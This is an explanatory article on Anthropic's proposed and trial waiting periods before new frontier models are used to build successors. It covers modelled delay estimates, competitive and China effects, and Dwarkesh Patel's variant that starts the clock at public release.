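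Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but said some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

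Parekh writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella agreed with the proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers need, did not. If the leaders of competing companies all say they want to slow down but hardly do so on their own, they may be waiting for one another.

### What the 14-day wait covers

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities, and a waiting period. During the waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

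Anthropic is already trying a 14-day waiting period. Häggström (2026) quotes its terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and Parekh describes an exception for safety and security work.

| Activity in the first 14 days after training | Does Anthropic's wait forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Research with the new model to make future models more capable | Yes |
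| The same research with an older model | No |
| Safety and security research with the new model | No |
| Selling the new model to customers | No |

The wait therefore doesn't directly delay anything a customer can buy. Anthropic has separately paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest.

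Customers would notice the effect of a waiting period later, when the next generation of models arrived. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March and company B finishes an equally good one on 31 March. Without a waiting period, A can start using its model for research 30 days before B. If only A waits 60 days, it starts on 30 April, 30 days after B, and B may then be first to offer customers something better. If both wait 60 days, A starts on 30 April and B on 30 May, so A keeps its 30-day lead.

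A rule that makes competing companies wait removes their main commercial reason not to, which is the fear of losing customers to a company that releases sooner. But customers still get better models later, and developers the rule doesn't cover can catch up.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, but investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the same weekend, so the rise may not have been a response to the pause. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

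### Is the wait long enough?

Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop building more powerful models altogether, calculated that if humans can no longer stop AI after six more generations, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by only 84 days. He generously assumed that no progress happens during the waits.

During a waiting period, the company still does research with its older model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unassisted research instead of 132. It can make up the difference in about five and a half days with the new model, so that is the length of the delay. If the new model made research four times as fast, the delay would be 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when each model is much better than the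 last, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

Researchers have estimated the total effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

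| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | | |

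Both analyses use the same model, so these estimates are not independent. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. His figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Taken at face value, the estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days (365 × 60/126). The wait would probably have to be longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days in the 14-day case to 2.1 in the 60-day case.

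Lifland still supports waiting periods and thinks the 14-day trial is useful practice for longer ones. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and he prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a stronger measure: a mandatory temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally.

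If a waiting period applied only to "significantly" better models, a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the new version and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The waiting period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. The proposal lets training continue during the wait, partly because stopping it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

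### Protection for leaders, and China

A waiting period could also protect the companies that are already ahead. In the earlier example, company A keeps its 30-day lead because the law stops B from using its new model sooner. Outside evaluators and audits also cost money, and Anthropic, with billions of dollars in revenue, can afford them more easily than a newcomer can. If fewer companies can catch up, customers may pay higher prices.

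Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which should help smaller ones. A start-up a year behind could keep working at full speed while the leaders waited, and would face the rule only once it had nearly caught up. Whether the law protected the leaders would depend largely on how close to the frontier a company had to be before the law applied.

Leading companies might also benefit from spending less. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best way to sell AI. If so, a common limit could improve companies' finances as well as safety. Voters therefore have reason to check the details of the law, though a rule that companies profit from can also protect the public.

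China is a harder problem, because an American law can't make Chinese developers wait. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the delay would use up 35% of a twelve-month lead or 69% of a six-month one.

Amodei wants tighter export controls on China to protect the American lead, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both therefore think the lead leaves time for some delay. Lifland doubts that any slowdown within that lead would be long enough. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing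 to it.

### Starting the clock at public release

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, supports a waiting period but wants it to begin only when a company releases the new model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), his main argument is that using a model to build a more powerful successor is even riskier than releasing it to users, who could get around its safeguards and do harm. A company that isn't confident enough to release a model therefore shouldn't use it to build a successor.

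Claude Mythos is an example of how much the start date of a waiting period could matter. A 60-day wait starting on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got the model, would have ended on 25 April. If the wait had started with the public release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it would have ended on 8 August, 15 weeks later.

Patel expects companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. If each release threatens more jobs, it may provoke the public and the government, while private use would attract less attention. Companies may also expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. He cites a leaked letter in which an investment fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. According to the letter, more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training,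 experiments and its own use of Claude.

If he is right, customers will lose influence even if they want new models as much as ever. His rule would restore some of that influence, because a company would have to offer a model to the public before using it to build the next one.

Patel's version of the rule would also give companies a new reason to rush releases. Under Amodei's version, the waiting period starts when training ends, so a company can spend two more months testing a model for public release without delaying its research. Under Patel's, each extra day of testing before release delays the successor by a day. If a company rushed out a model that is very good at hacking, strangers would bear much of the risk. Regulators might therefore need to require safety tests before release as well.

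AdamYedidia found the proposal convincing overall but doubted that a trouble-free public release would be good evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor. Customers might discover that the model books the wrong hotel or helps a thief, but hardly any would ask it to design a more powerful AI.
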